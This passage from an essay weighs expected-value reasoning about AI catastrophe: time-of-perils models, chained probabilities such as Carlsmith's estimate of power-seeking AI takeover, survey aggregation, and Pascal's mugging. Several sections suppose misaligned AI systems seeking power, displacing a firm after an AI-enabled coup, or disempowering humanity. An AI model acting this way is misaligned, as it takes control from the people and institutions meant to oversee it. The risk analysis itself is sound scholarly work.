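If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus everything after it, or v + V, which simplifies to v/r. Multiplying the two gives

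f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of halving the risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% or 2% is worth half a century of human life in either case. When the risk is high, halving it lowers it by more percentage points, but humanity will probably not survive long enough afterwards to benefit much.

Other assumptions raise the action's value less than one might expect. If the starting risk were 20% and the action cut the risk by 10% in every future century, it would be worth only five-ninths of a century. If each century's value were proportional to its place in the sequence, cutting this century's risk by 10% would be worth half a century.

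A high current risk implies astronomical stakes only if we assume that the risk will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century.

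Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds them all unconvincing. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk enough. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but the economic model behind this idea treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks come from technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

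Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason to expect the risk to fall, which is that AI itself might end the dangerous period. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. A commenter on a summary by Riley Harris objected that most people who expect the risk to fall do so mainly for this reason. Another thought Thorstad was right to keep the paper to one subject. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, complained that Thorstad ignores uncertainty about the model itself. The complaint has some force. Suppose the risk this century is 20%, with a 90% chance that it stays at 20% and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% from next century. Cutting this century's risk is then worth about 21 times as much as in the simple model.

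### Entrenchment instead of extinction

Thorstad doesn't model catastrophes that people survive, though he doubts that including them would make prevention more important. His reasoning carries over to a lasting regime with one change to the duration formula. A free world might later fall under an equally bad regime anyway. If the yearly chance of this is r, the loss from a regime that takes power now is

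L = 0.3 / (h + d + r).

In the worked example, the 0.3% chance of harm over 15 years is about 0.02% a year. If that risk never changed, a regime that could never fall would do 0.3/0.0002 = 1,500 world-years of harm without discounting, rather than an unlimited amount. The safeguard, which halves the risk for the next 15 years, would prevent 2.25 world-years of harm. If the risk were ten times as high, the safeguard would reduce the probability of harm by ten times as much, but each prevented takeover would avert only a tenth as much harm, so the total would still be 2.25. For a regime that lasts about a century, the later risk hardly matters, because h is much larger than r.

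If the risk fell to a hundredth of its current level after the 15 years, the safeguard would save 225 world-years. The technology described in *AGI and Lock-in* could cause such a fall, because a stable institution could protect democratic voting or basic rights just as it could protect a dictator's wishes. Anyone who thinks AI could make tyranny permanent therefore has some reason to think it could make freedom permanent too, which would make getting through the next few decades safely more valuable.

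Survivable regimes also differ from extinction in that they can change the risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours notes that concentrated power could prevent war between great powers and keep dangerous biological tools out of most people's hands. If only extinction could end either future, rulers who made each year's welfare 30% lower would still increase total expected welfare if they cut the yearly risk of extinction by more than 30%. But 80,000 Hours argues that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce the same dangers without a dictatorship. It adds that the struggle to become the sole ruler might make powerful actors take greater risks, and considers it unclear whether concentration would make the other risks from AI better or worse overall.

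## How to multiply the probabilities correctly

The worked example multiplies three probabilities to get a 0.3% chance of lasting harm. It is easy to use the wrong numbers in this calculation, and some of the resulting errors are large enough to change whether a safeguard seems worthwhile.

### The chain rule

The probability that three events all happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

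where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the events influence one another.

In the example, 500 out of 10,000 equally likely futures contain the advance. The 20% for concentrated control is a share of those 500, not of all 10,000. An estimate of how likely firms are to control AI that doesn't assume the advance has happened is a different probability.

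*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses the chain rule to estimate the risk of a misaligned takeover by 2070. It gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain by having power over people.

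| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
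| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who rejects the 5% can see which premise to dispute, and Carlsmith encourages readers to use their own forecast for the first one. But the total is very sensitive to the inputs. If the first five figures were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be 10%, and few people could say with confidence whether those figures or Carlsmith's were better. Carlsmith tried low and high values and got totals from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

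Carlsmith's 5% cannot be used as an estimate of the risk from firms, because he explicitly leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people. His method can still be applied to that risk, with the same difficulties.

### Ignoring dependence

Suppose there is a 90% chance that we live in a slow world, where the advance has a 2% chance of happening and, if it does, a 5% chance of leaving a few firms in control. There is a 10% chance that we live in a fast world, where those chances are 32% and 80%.

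The average chance of the advance is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, as in the worked example. The average chance of concentration is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.6%, which is wrong. To get the right answer, we have to multiply within each world and only then average:

0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.80 = 0.0265, or 2.65%.

The correct probability of concentration given the advance is therefore 2.65/5 = 53%, not 12.5%. The advance would be evidence that we are in the fast world. That world supplies 3.2 of the 5 percentage points, so its probability rises from 10% to 64% if the advance happens. The 12.5% figure is too low because it was calculated with the fast world still at 10%.

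With the worked example's other figures, the safeguard is worth a net three days or so of the world's welfare using the wrong product, and about 36 days using the right one. The example's 20% is not necessarily too low. If someone reached it by imagining the advance and asking what would follow, it already reflects the dependence, and raising it would count the dependence twice.

Dependence can also lower the risk. If a fast advance were most likely to come from open research that anyone could copy, the chance of concentration might be 5% in the fast world and about 13.3% in the slow one. The average would still be 12.5%, but the correct conditional probability would be 8%.

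The effect of a safeguard needs the same treatment. In the original two-world example, a new law might halve the risk in the slow world but remove only a tenth of it in the fast one, where events move too quickly for the regulator to respond. Weighted by the probability of each world, the average reduction would be 46%. But almost all of the risk is in the fast world, so the law would remove only about 11% of the total.

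### Too many stages, or too few

If each of six stages has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is about 26%. At 70% each, it is about 12%. Slightly underestimating the probability of every stage can therefore more than halve the result, and the effect grows with the number of stages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his account and replies to it. Yudkowsky says that people often multiply absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones, and that even those who know to use conditional probabilities adjust them too little when they only imagine that the earlier stages have happened. His example is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's path to the 2016 nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by what he thought of Trump's chances beforehand,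 not by what he would have thought after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky adds that people overlook other ways of reaching a stage and tend to choose middling probabilities. Anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can therefore list more stages and let readers estimate the probability of each.

The same thing can happen to premise 2. Suppose a sceptic splits the 20% for concentrated control into four stages: a few firms pull ahead, rivals fail to catch up, governments don't intervene, and the public can't make them intervene. The stages must average about 67% for the total to stay at 20%. If the sceptic is unsure about each stage and says 50%, the total falls to about 6% without any new evidence, and the safeguard is no longer worth its cost.

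Yudkowsky's worst example was Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that they took account of what success at the earlier stages would imply. For instance, a future able to scan a frozen brain would probably have cheap computers, so the cost of simulating the brain was unlikely to be the obstacle. Kaufman had also wanted cryonics to work. But Kaufman conceded that an early version of the calculation had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

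More generally, Kaufman thinks that working through the stages helps people with large, uncertain questions. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a process by estimating the share who get through each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total. This is some support for the method, but a business can usually measure how many people drop out at each step, while nobody has a record of firms getting through the stages of premise 2.

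Carlsmith acknowledges the same biases, and points out that using very few premises can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. As a check, the report repeats the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. The agreement is only weak evidence, since Carlsmith already had the six-premise answer in mind and was trying to be consistent with it.

The shorter version is still useful for finding a route that the longer one omits. In the six-premise version, the probability that incentives are strong and safe systems are difficult to build is 80% × 40% = 32%. The three-premise version drops the requirement for strong incentives and gives a 35% probability that safe systems are difficult to build. The extra three percentage points must come from the 20% of cases in which incentives are weak, which implies a 15% chance that safe systems are difficult to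 build in those cases. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example. Carlsmith treats the 5% as a lower bound for this reason and would add perhaps a percentage point or two, though he calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

Leaving out a necessary stage makes the final probability too high instead. If someone goes straight from the advance to abuse and multiplies 5% by 30%, they get 1.5%, five times the example's figure.

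Alternative routes need a different calculation. Suppose that, given the advance, firms have an 8% chance of gaining control by a power grab, 10% by economic means and 4% by controlling what people know. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.96) = 0.205, or about 20%.

The probability that at least one route occurs would be 22% if no two could happen together, and 10% if the less likely routes never occurred without the most likely one. An analyst who considered only power grabs would report 8%.

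Long lists of routes can mislead in the same way as long lists of stages. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of at least one, and a pessimist can always raise the total by adding more routes. It helps to estimate the total directly as well and check that the estimates are consistent. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, and the chances of war with Russia and war with China at 50% each. These estimates are consistent only if that person expects to fight either both countries or neither.

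### Averaging forecasts

Two forecasts of 0.1% and 10% have an arithmetic mean of about 5%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%. The right way to combine the forecasts depends on what the two numbers represent.

Suppose that half the houses in a town have good wiring and a 0.1% chance of burning down this year, while the other half have bad wiring and a 10% chance. Out of 10,000 houses, about 5 with good wiring and 500 with bad wiring will burn. An insurer who cannot tell the two kinds apart needs to charge for a risk of 5.05%, the arithmetic mean. An insurer who used the geometric mean, 1%, would collect only enough to cover 100 of the 505 fires.

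If the 0.1% and the 10% come from two people who have looked at the same evidence, the case for the arithmetic mean is weaker. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which has outperformed the arithmetic mean in large tests on past forecasts. The two methods treat outliers very differently. If nine people say 0.01% and one says 50%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.025%. Whether to listen to the tenth person depends on what that person knows, and no formula can determine that.

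This choice matters a great deal in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Bates surveyed 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, about how likely each stage of a misaligned takeover would be if someone had invented artificial general intelligence. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises. A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds came to about 1.6%, the essay's headline estimate. The arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.7%.

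Bates is right that the spread of the results matters. A single low answer makes the whole product low, because the other probabilities can't exceed 100% and so can't raise it. Just over half of the simulated worlds therefore had a risk below 3%, though the average was much higher.

But 1.6% cannot be the overall probability if those worlds represent the ways things might really be. In about 5% of them, the risk was at least 50%. That 5% alone contributes at least 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5 percentage points, which is already more than 1.6. Someone deciding what to spend on prevention needs the arithmetic mean, as the insurer does.

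Another objection is that the simulation mixes answers from different people. Suppose Ann gives 10% for each of six stages and Ben gives 99%. Ann's overall probability is one in a million, Ben's is about 94%, and the average of the two is 47%. If we pick one of their answers at random for each stage, the average overall probability is only 2.6%, because most combinations include some of Ann's low figures. Mixing repeats the error of ignoring dependence, this time in forecasters' accuracy, because it assumes that if Ben is right about one stage, he is no more likely to be right about the next.

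The survey's own data show how much both choices matter.

| How the answers were multiplied | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed between respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 17% | 2.3% |

Missing answers explain some of the difference between the rows. Even so, answers from the same 42 people can produce a risk estimate of 1.6% or 17%, depending on how an analyst combines them. For expected loss, the arithmetic mean of each person's total seems the best starting point if the respondents deserve roughly equal trust.

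### Counting one future twice

Suppose a company uses its AI to take control of a country, and 20 years later the AI takes control from the company. Someone adding up the harm from firms will count this future, and so will someone adding up the harm from misaligned AI. If the two totals are then added together, the same future appears twice. The correct sum is

P(F or M) = P(F) + P(M) − P(F and M),

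where F is a harmful seizure of power by a firm and M is a misaligned takeover. If these have chances of 3% and 5%, and 1% of futures contain both, the chance of at least one is 7%, not 8%.

The harm also has to be divided between the firm and the AI. In the worked example, a firm's abuse does 30 world-years of harm. Suppose that in a third of these cases the AI displaces the firm after 20 years, so that the firm is responsible for only 6 world-years. The average then falls to 22 world-years, and the safeguard's net benefit falls from nine days to about five. A policymaker also has to ask whether the safeguard would have prevented the later AI takeover and, if so, list that benefit separately in the case for the safeguard.

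Some futures are hard to classify as either a human takeover or an AI takeover. For example, a misaligned AI might leave a human ruler nominally in charge for years because other governments prefer to deal with a person. This possibility came up in an online discussion of Davidson's work on AI-enabled coups, where readers disagreed about how a human takeover would change the remaining risk of an AI takeover.

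Davidson said that preventing coups would be important even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One reader thought that, on this assumption, a human takeover might be desirable. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and has a 20% chance of happening. A human takeover that ended the race to build AI and removed this risk would destroy 10% of the future's value but prevent an expected loss of 20%.

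The reply was that a human takeover would mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI to carry it out, and cannot easily use people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the coup. A misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. If the AI instead hands power to the plotter, that suggests its developers made it obedient and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

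The calculation should therefore use the chance of an AI takeover in those futures where a human takeover would have succeeded, not the 20%. If that chance were 3%, the human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value and save 3%.

People in the discussion agreed less about how much AI risk would remain after a coup. A coup might end competition between companies in one country but leave the race with other countries as reckless as before. A country with a large lead might soon end that race too, but one with close rivals could not. An AI that had used people to seize one country might keep using them until it no longer needed to. Nobody estimated how likely these possibilities were, so the discussion gives no basis for subtracting a fixed amount of AI risk whenever a person takes over.

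### Reporting the result

A single figure such as 0.3% doesn't show most of this. Suppose, again for illustration, that an analyst thinks the chance of the advance might be 2%, 5% or 20%, the chance of concentrated control 5%, 20% or 50%, and the chance of lasting abuse 10%, 30% or 60%. If each value is equally likely and the three inputs are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations. The resulting chance of harm ranges from 0.01% to 6%, with a median of 0.3%, as in the worked example. But the mean is 0.75%, two and a half times the median, and the three worst combinations account for more than half of it.

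The safeguard is not worth adopting in 10 of the 27 combinations, but at the mean risk it gains about 34 days of the world's welfare. The median and the mean are both worth reporting, because a reader who saw only the median would underestimate the expected loss, and one who saw only the mean might not realise that the risk is probably below it.

The analyst should also show how much each input affects the result. In the table, one input changes at a time while the other two stay at their middle values.

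| Input | Range | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The advance | 2% to 20% | 0.12% to 1.2% |
| Concentrated control, given the advance | 5% to 50% | 0.08% to 0.75% |
| Lasting abuse, given that control | 10% to 60% | 0.1% to 0.6% |

Here the first two inputs matter most, so better evidence about them would help most. Bates did something similar with the survey and found that low-risk and high-risk worlds differed especially in whether people could contain a power-seeking AI. To calculate expected loss, the list of inputs must also include how long the harm lasts.

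Finally, the report should state which inputs the analyst expects to rise and fall together. Carlsmith found that drawing values at random from a range for each premise gave a narrower spread than setting them all low or all high, but that this method missed some of the correlations between them. Suppose that, in the 27-combination example, the three low values always occur together, as do the three middle values and the three high ones. The mean then rises from 0.75% to 2.1% without any change to the individual estimates, while the median stays at 0.3%.

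## Whether very small probabilities should count

Under the rule of choice in premise 5, a large enough harm can justify a precaution no matter how unlikely the harm is. Critics of work on AI risk often object that a person who follows this rule can be talked into anything. The objection comes from a puzzle about a mugger, and whether it applies here depends on which probability one uses.

### Pascal's mugging

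Eliezer Yudkowsky named the puzzle in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers: 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all of them 3s, 7.6 trillion levels high. The fourth arrow makes the number incomparably larger again. The victim may think the threat absurdly unlikely. But even if its probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying the number of deaths by that probability would barely reduce it.

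In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A short program can describe the huge number 3↑↑↑↑3, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that reasoned this way might let such threats determine all its decisions, and he said he had no satisfactory solution.

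Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with a bribe. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal answers sensibly that the larger promise is much less believable. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can deliver any finite reward, and Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the mugger will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is

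10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

less the one day given up. Pascal maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how valuable happy days can be. He hands over the wallet.

Someone who maximizes expected value accepts a loss c for a probability p of gaining V whenever V is greater than c/p. If values have no upper limit, a mugger can always name a large enough V, however small p is.

### The case for fanaticism

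Fanaticism is the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest good, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than having the modest good for certain. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also defines it for harms, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

Few philosophers have defended for its own sake the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a modest benefit that is certain. Wilkinson defends it in *In defence of fanaticism*, using a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first will certainly save someone from dying of malaria. The second researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research seems wrong,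 but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In others, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse conclusions. Suppose a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. It might still be better than saving one person for certain. But if we multiply the number of lives in both options of that second choice by 1,000, the certain option becomes at least as good as the gamble, so the ranking changes although the odds and the structure of the choice are the same. To avoid this, one could say that the gamble is no better than any certain benefit,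 even a trivial one. He shows that somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must then be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Another problem with some ways of rejecting fanaticism is that the right choice can depend on events it cannot affect. If extra value counts for less when the world already contains a lot of it, a donor choosing between charities today may need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt. Other ways avoid this problem, but Wilkinson argues that people who adopt them must sometimes decline to rank two options even though they already know how they would rank them if they learned more.

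### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to treat very small probabilities has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability to 99.9% of what it was, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

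In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, it is reckless to think the last ticket is better than the first, and timid to think that one of the swaps was a mistake and would have been one however large the new prize. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. The only other option is to reject transitivity, the principle that a series of improvements must end with something better than it started with, and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

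Beckstead and Thomas give an example that makes timidity hard to accept, even though it looks like the moderate choice. A raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000, except that 1% of the time it will malfunction and save 999. That is clearly an improvement. The engineer then offers 100,000 lives and 998 in a malfunction, and so on until a malfunction saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that the final machine, which has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, is no better than the original. Yet each change made the machine save ten times as many people when it works and only one fewer when it malfunctions.

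Recklessness has its own paradoxes. A reckless person can construct a gamble that is better than every one of its possible results, so whatever they won, they would want to exchange it for another try. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward.

Beckstead and Thomas think that timidity about harms is, if anything, harder to defend than timidity about benefits. A timid person would refuse an enormous reduction in the amount of suffering if it came with a very slight increase in the chance of suffering. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the fully general intuition against fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, including that any outcome can be made better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow some options to be incomparable, so that neither the long shot nor the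 certain good has to be better than the other.

These results make it harder to dismiss expected value merely because it implies that Pascal should accept a bad bargain. But they are no reason to pay muggers, since a theory can be the least bad available and still be wrong about extreme cases. Three proposals would keep expected value for ordinary decisions without requiring anyone to pay the mugger.

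### Bounded utility

One proposal is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can count. If no harm, however large, can count for more than B, then preventing a harm with probability p is never worth more than p × B.

For instance, a loss of L world-years might count as

U = B × (1 − e^(−L/B)).

With an illustrative limit of 1,000 world-years, the worked example's loss of 30 counts as 29.6, so the safeguard is worth almost exactly as much as before. A loss of 300,000 world-years counts as only 1,000. The safeguard would stop being worthwhile only if the limit were below about 16 world-years. A limit that low implies that no catastrophe, however long or severe, could be worse than losing 16 years of everyone's welfare.

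The drawback is that differences between very large harms count for almost nothing. With the limit at 1,000, increasing a loss from 5,000 world-years to 10,000 counts for less than a quarter as much as the century of abuse in the worked example. The limit also makes a coin toss between no loss and a loss of a million world-years better than a certain loss of 5,000, even though the coin toss has an expected loss 100 times as large. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that bad lives matter less when there are already many of them.

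A limit on total value also creates the dependence on remote events that Wilkinson objects to. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies to bring total value close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add very little value.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Part of his reasoning, as Wilkinson reports it, is that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well on average over many gambles, but nobody lives long enough to take so many one-in-a-quadrillion gambles that the results average out. Wilkinson finds this fairly persuasive for choices about one's own life but less so for morality, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people,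 and their gambles can average out.

The effect of a threshold also depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Ten years of happy life could unfold in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and a person who ignored each of them would see no value in the ten years. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers this problem inescapable for views that ignore small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas partly fix it by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, but they still need a threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives could then be no better than a chance of creating one, merely because the first was a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second was just above it.

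The same difficulty arises when a decision is divided over time. The worked example's safeguard lowers the probability of harm by 0.15 percentage points over 15 years, or about one in 3.7 million per day. A government that ignored probabilities below one in a million would adopt the safeguard if it decided once for the whole period, but reject it if it decided one day at a time.

Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who ignore small probabilities can be led into a series of trades that leaves them certainly worse off. This is because they violate Independence, the principle that if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B. Suppose Clara ignores probabilities below 1%. She values a 2% chance of £1,000 at £20, so she prefers it to £10 for certain. Now suppose she has a ticket that gives her this 2% chance if a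 game takes place, and the game has a one-in-four chance of taking place. Her overall chance of winning is 0.5%, which she ignores, so she will pay £1 to exchange her ticket for one that pays £10 if the game takes place. If it does, she will pay another £1 to change back, which leaves her with her original ticket and £2 poorer. If the game is cancelled, she has still lost the first £1.

Clara could avoid this by foreseeing the trades, or by making a plan and sticking to it. Kosonen considers various such solutions and concludes that the problem still undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities. Much of her argument also applies to other theories that violate Independence. Thresholds might not greatly change the practical conclusions anyway. According to a summary of another of her papers, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, she argues that ignoring small probabilities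 does not undermine the case for trying to improve the distant future.

### Penalties on claims of vast influence

The remaining proposal keeps expected value but lowers the probability as the stakes rise. In a 2009 reply to Bostrom, Baumann points out that Pascal commits himself to a probability before he hears how large the reward is. If Pascal's trust fell as the promise grew, the mugger could not win simply by naming a bigger number. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger claims to use one mechanism, magic, that would work equally well for any reward. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the magic is real has no obvious reason to think it would stop working beyond a particular number of happy days.

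In his original post, Yudkowsky considers reducing the probability of any hypothesis that would take an enormous amount of computation to simulate, which he calls "a hack". The same reasoning would make the galaxies more likely to be small lights on a painted backdrop than to be real.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more promising version, now known as the leverage penalty, in a comment on that post. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, since most people must be among those affected. The prior probability of being such a person should therefore be no higher than about 1/N. Multiplying that by N lives gives an expected value of at most about one life, however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by claiming a larger N.

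The penalty makes very large claims almost impossible to prove. If a mugger claimed power over 10³⁰ people, his victim would need evidence about 10³⁰ times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Hardly any experience is that strong, because the chance of a hallucination or a trick is much higher than one in 10³⁰. The victim would have to keep disbelieving the mugger even if he opened a hole in the sky. Yudkowsky has criticised the proposal.

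For the running example, however, the penalty is mild. When a whole society decides about a safeguard, nearly as many people choose as are affected, at least in the first generation, so they claim no special influence. One campaigner who claims a small chance of changing the lives of 8 billion people does face a penalty, with a prior of about one in 8 billion. Ordinary evidence, such as a job in the ministry drafting the law, could raise that prior a great deal.

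### Society's choice

For an individual deciding what to do, a gamble is Pascalian when the chance that acting will make a difference is tiny, even if the baseline risk is high. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger offers to rig the toss in favor of heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but it would still be foolish to pay, because the chance that paying changes the outcome is close to zero. For the same reason, the common reply that the risk from AI is high doesn't answer the charge of Pascal's mugging when an individual is deciding whether to act.

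In the worked example, the baseline risk is 0.3%. The safeguard halves it, a reduction of 0.15 percentage points, or 1,500 in a million. A high baseline risk often implies that a government can make a real difference, since governments can usually do something about a danger if they try. But that is a substantive assumption, listed separately as premise 5.

People routinely take precautions against much smaller chances than 1,500 in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes caused by engine failure are rarer than one in a million flights. Airlines still train pilots to fly with a dead engine, and pilots plan before take-off for an engine failure that most of them will never experience. An asteroid large enough to threaten all of humanity hits Earth in perhaps one century in a million, or one in ten million, but few people think astronomers are wasting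 their time by looking for one. These precautions may sometimes cost more than they are worth, but comparing their cost with their expected benefit would show this without a special rule against small probabilities.

The seatbelt comparison has limits. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. Wearing a seatbelt takes little effort, and a driver who would do it to guard against a one-in-a-million risk would not give up a career for the same odds. The safeguard in the worked example reduces everyone's welfare by about a week's worth in total, spread over 15 years, which is much closer to wearing a seatbelt than to giving up a career. A precaution that cost a tenth of world output every year would need a separate justification.

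### One person's contribution

The numbers are very different for one person. Suppose that someone's work adds one chance in 100,000 that the safeguard will be adopted. The probability that this work prevents the harm is

0.00001 × 0.0015 = 0.000000015,

or 1.5 in 100 million. That is about 67 times smaller than one in a million.

Expected value still favours the work. If adopted, the safeguard has a net benefit of 0.025 world-years. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1-in-100,000 chance of securing that benefit is worth about 2,000 years of one person's welfare, which would justify spending a 40-year career on it. But the career would almost certainly change nothing, and whether this makes it Pascalian depends on what probability one considers too small to act on. Nobody seriously objects to acting on a probability of one in a hundred, and many people would balk at one in ten billion. The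 figure of 1.5 in 100 million falls between these, in the range where people disagree.

Voting suggests that acting on such a small chance can be reasonable. The chance that one vote decides an election with n voters is often estimated at between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the race is. With 100 million voters, that is between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about the same as the campaigner's chance. Because the result affects everyone in the country, a public-spirited citizen can reasonably think voting is worthwhile. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risks to voting in this way, and criticizes the use of the term for any case with high stakes, regardless of the probability.

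However, voting takes an hour, and there are other reasons to do it. Elections work only if most people take part, and a vote changes the margin even when it doesn't change the winner. More importantly, the voter's probability comes from a well-understood model and many past elections, whereas the campaigner's one in 100,000 is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

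The guess may be too low. The future of AI is unsettled, and most people who care about it are within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. Policymakers are often willing to meet members of the public, and many already distrust large technology companies. Suppose a message has to pass through four people, each with a 10% chance of convincing the next, and the person it finally reaches has a 10% chance of deciding the matter. The overall chance is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If each figure were 20%, it would be about one in 3,000. To have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the harm, a person would need to raise the chance that the safeguard is adopted by about one in 1,500. A senior official or a company's head of policy could plausibly do that, but most citizens could not.

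Short chains of acquaintance show that people can reach the powerful, but not that they can persuade them, and the companies' lobbyists have even shorter chains. A campaigner can also do harm, for example by provoking a backlash or promoting a safeguard that turns out to strengthen the largest firms. If the chance of helping is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of doing equal harm is 0.8 in 100,000, the expected benefit is only a fifth of what it would be without the risk of harm. People who work on AI risk disagree about which of their colleagues' projects make matters worse, so the reduction could be substantial.

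Still, it would be odd to dismiss one person's effort if many such efforts together would clearly be worthwhile. If 10,000 people each independently had one chance in 100,000 of getting the safeguard adopted, together they would have nearly a 10% chance. Their combined effort would then be worth almost a day of the whole world's welfare in expectation, all of which would be lost if each of them followed a rule of ignoring their own contribution. This consideration is strongest when the others will take part, since a person campaigning alone has only the one chance in 100,000.

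### When the argument becomes Pascalian

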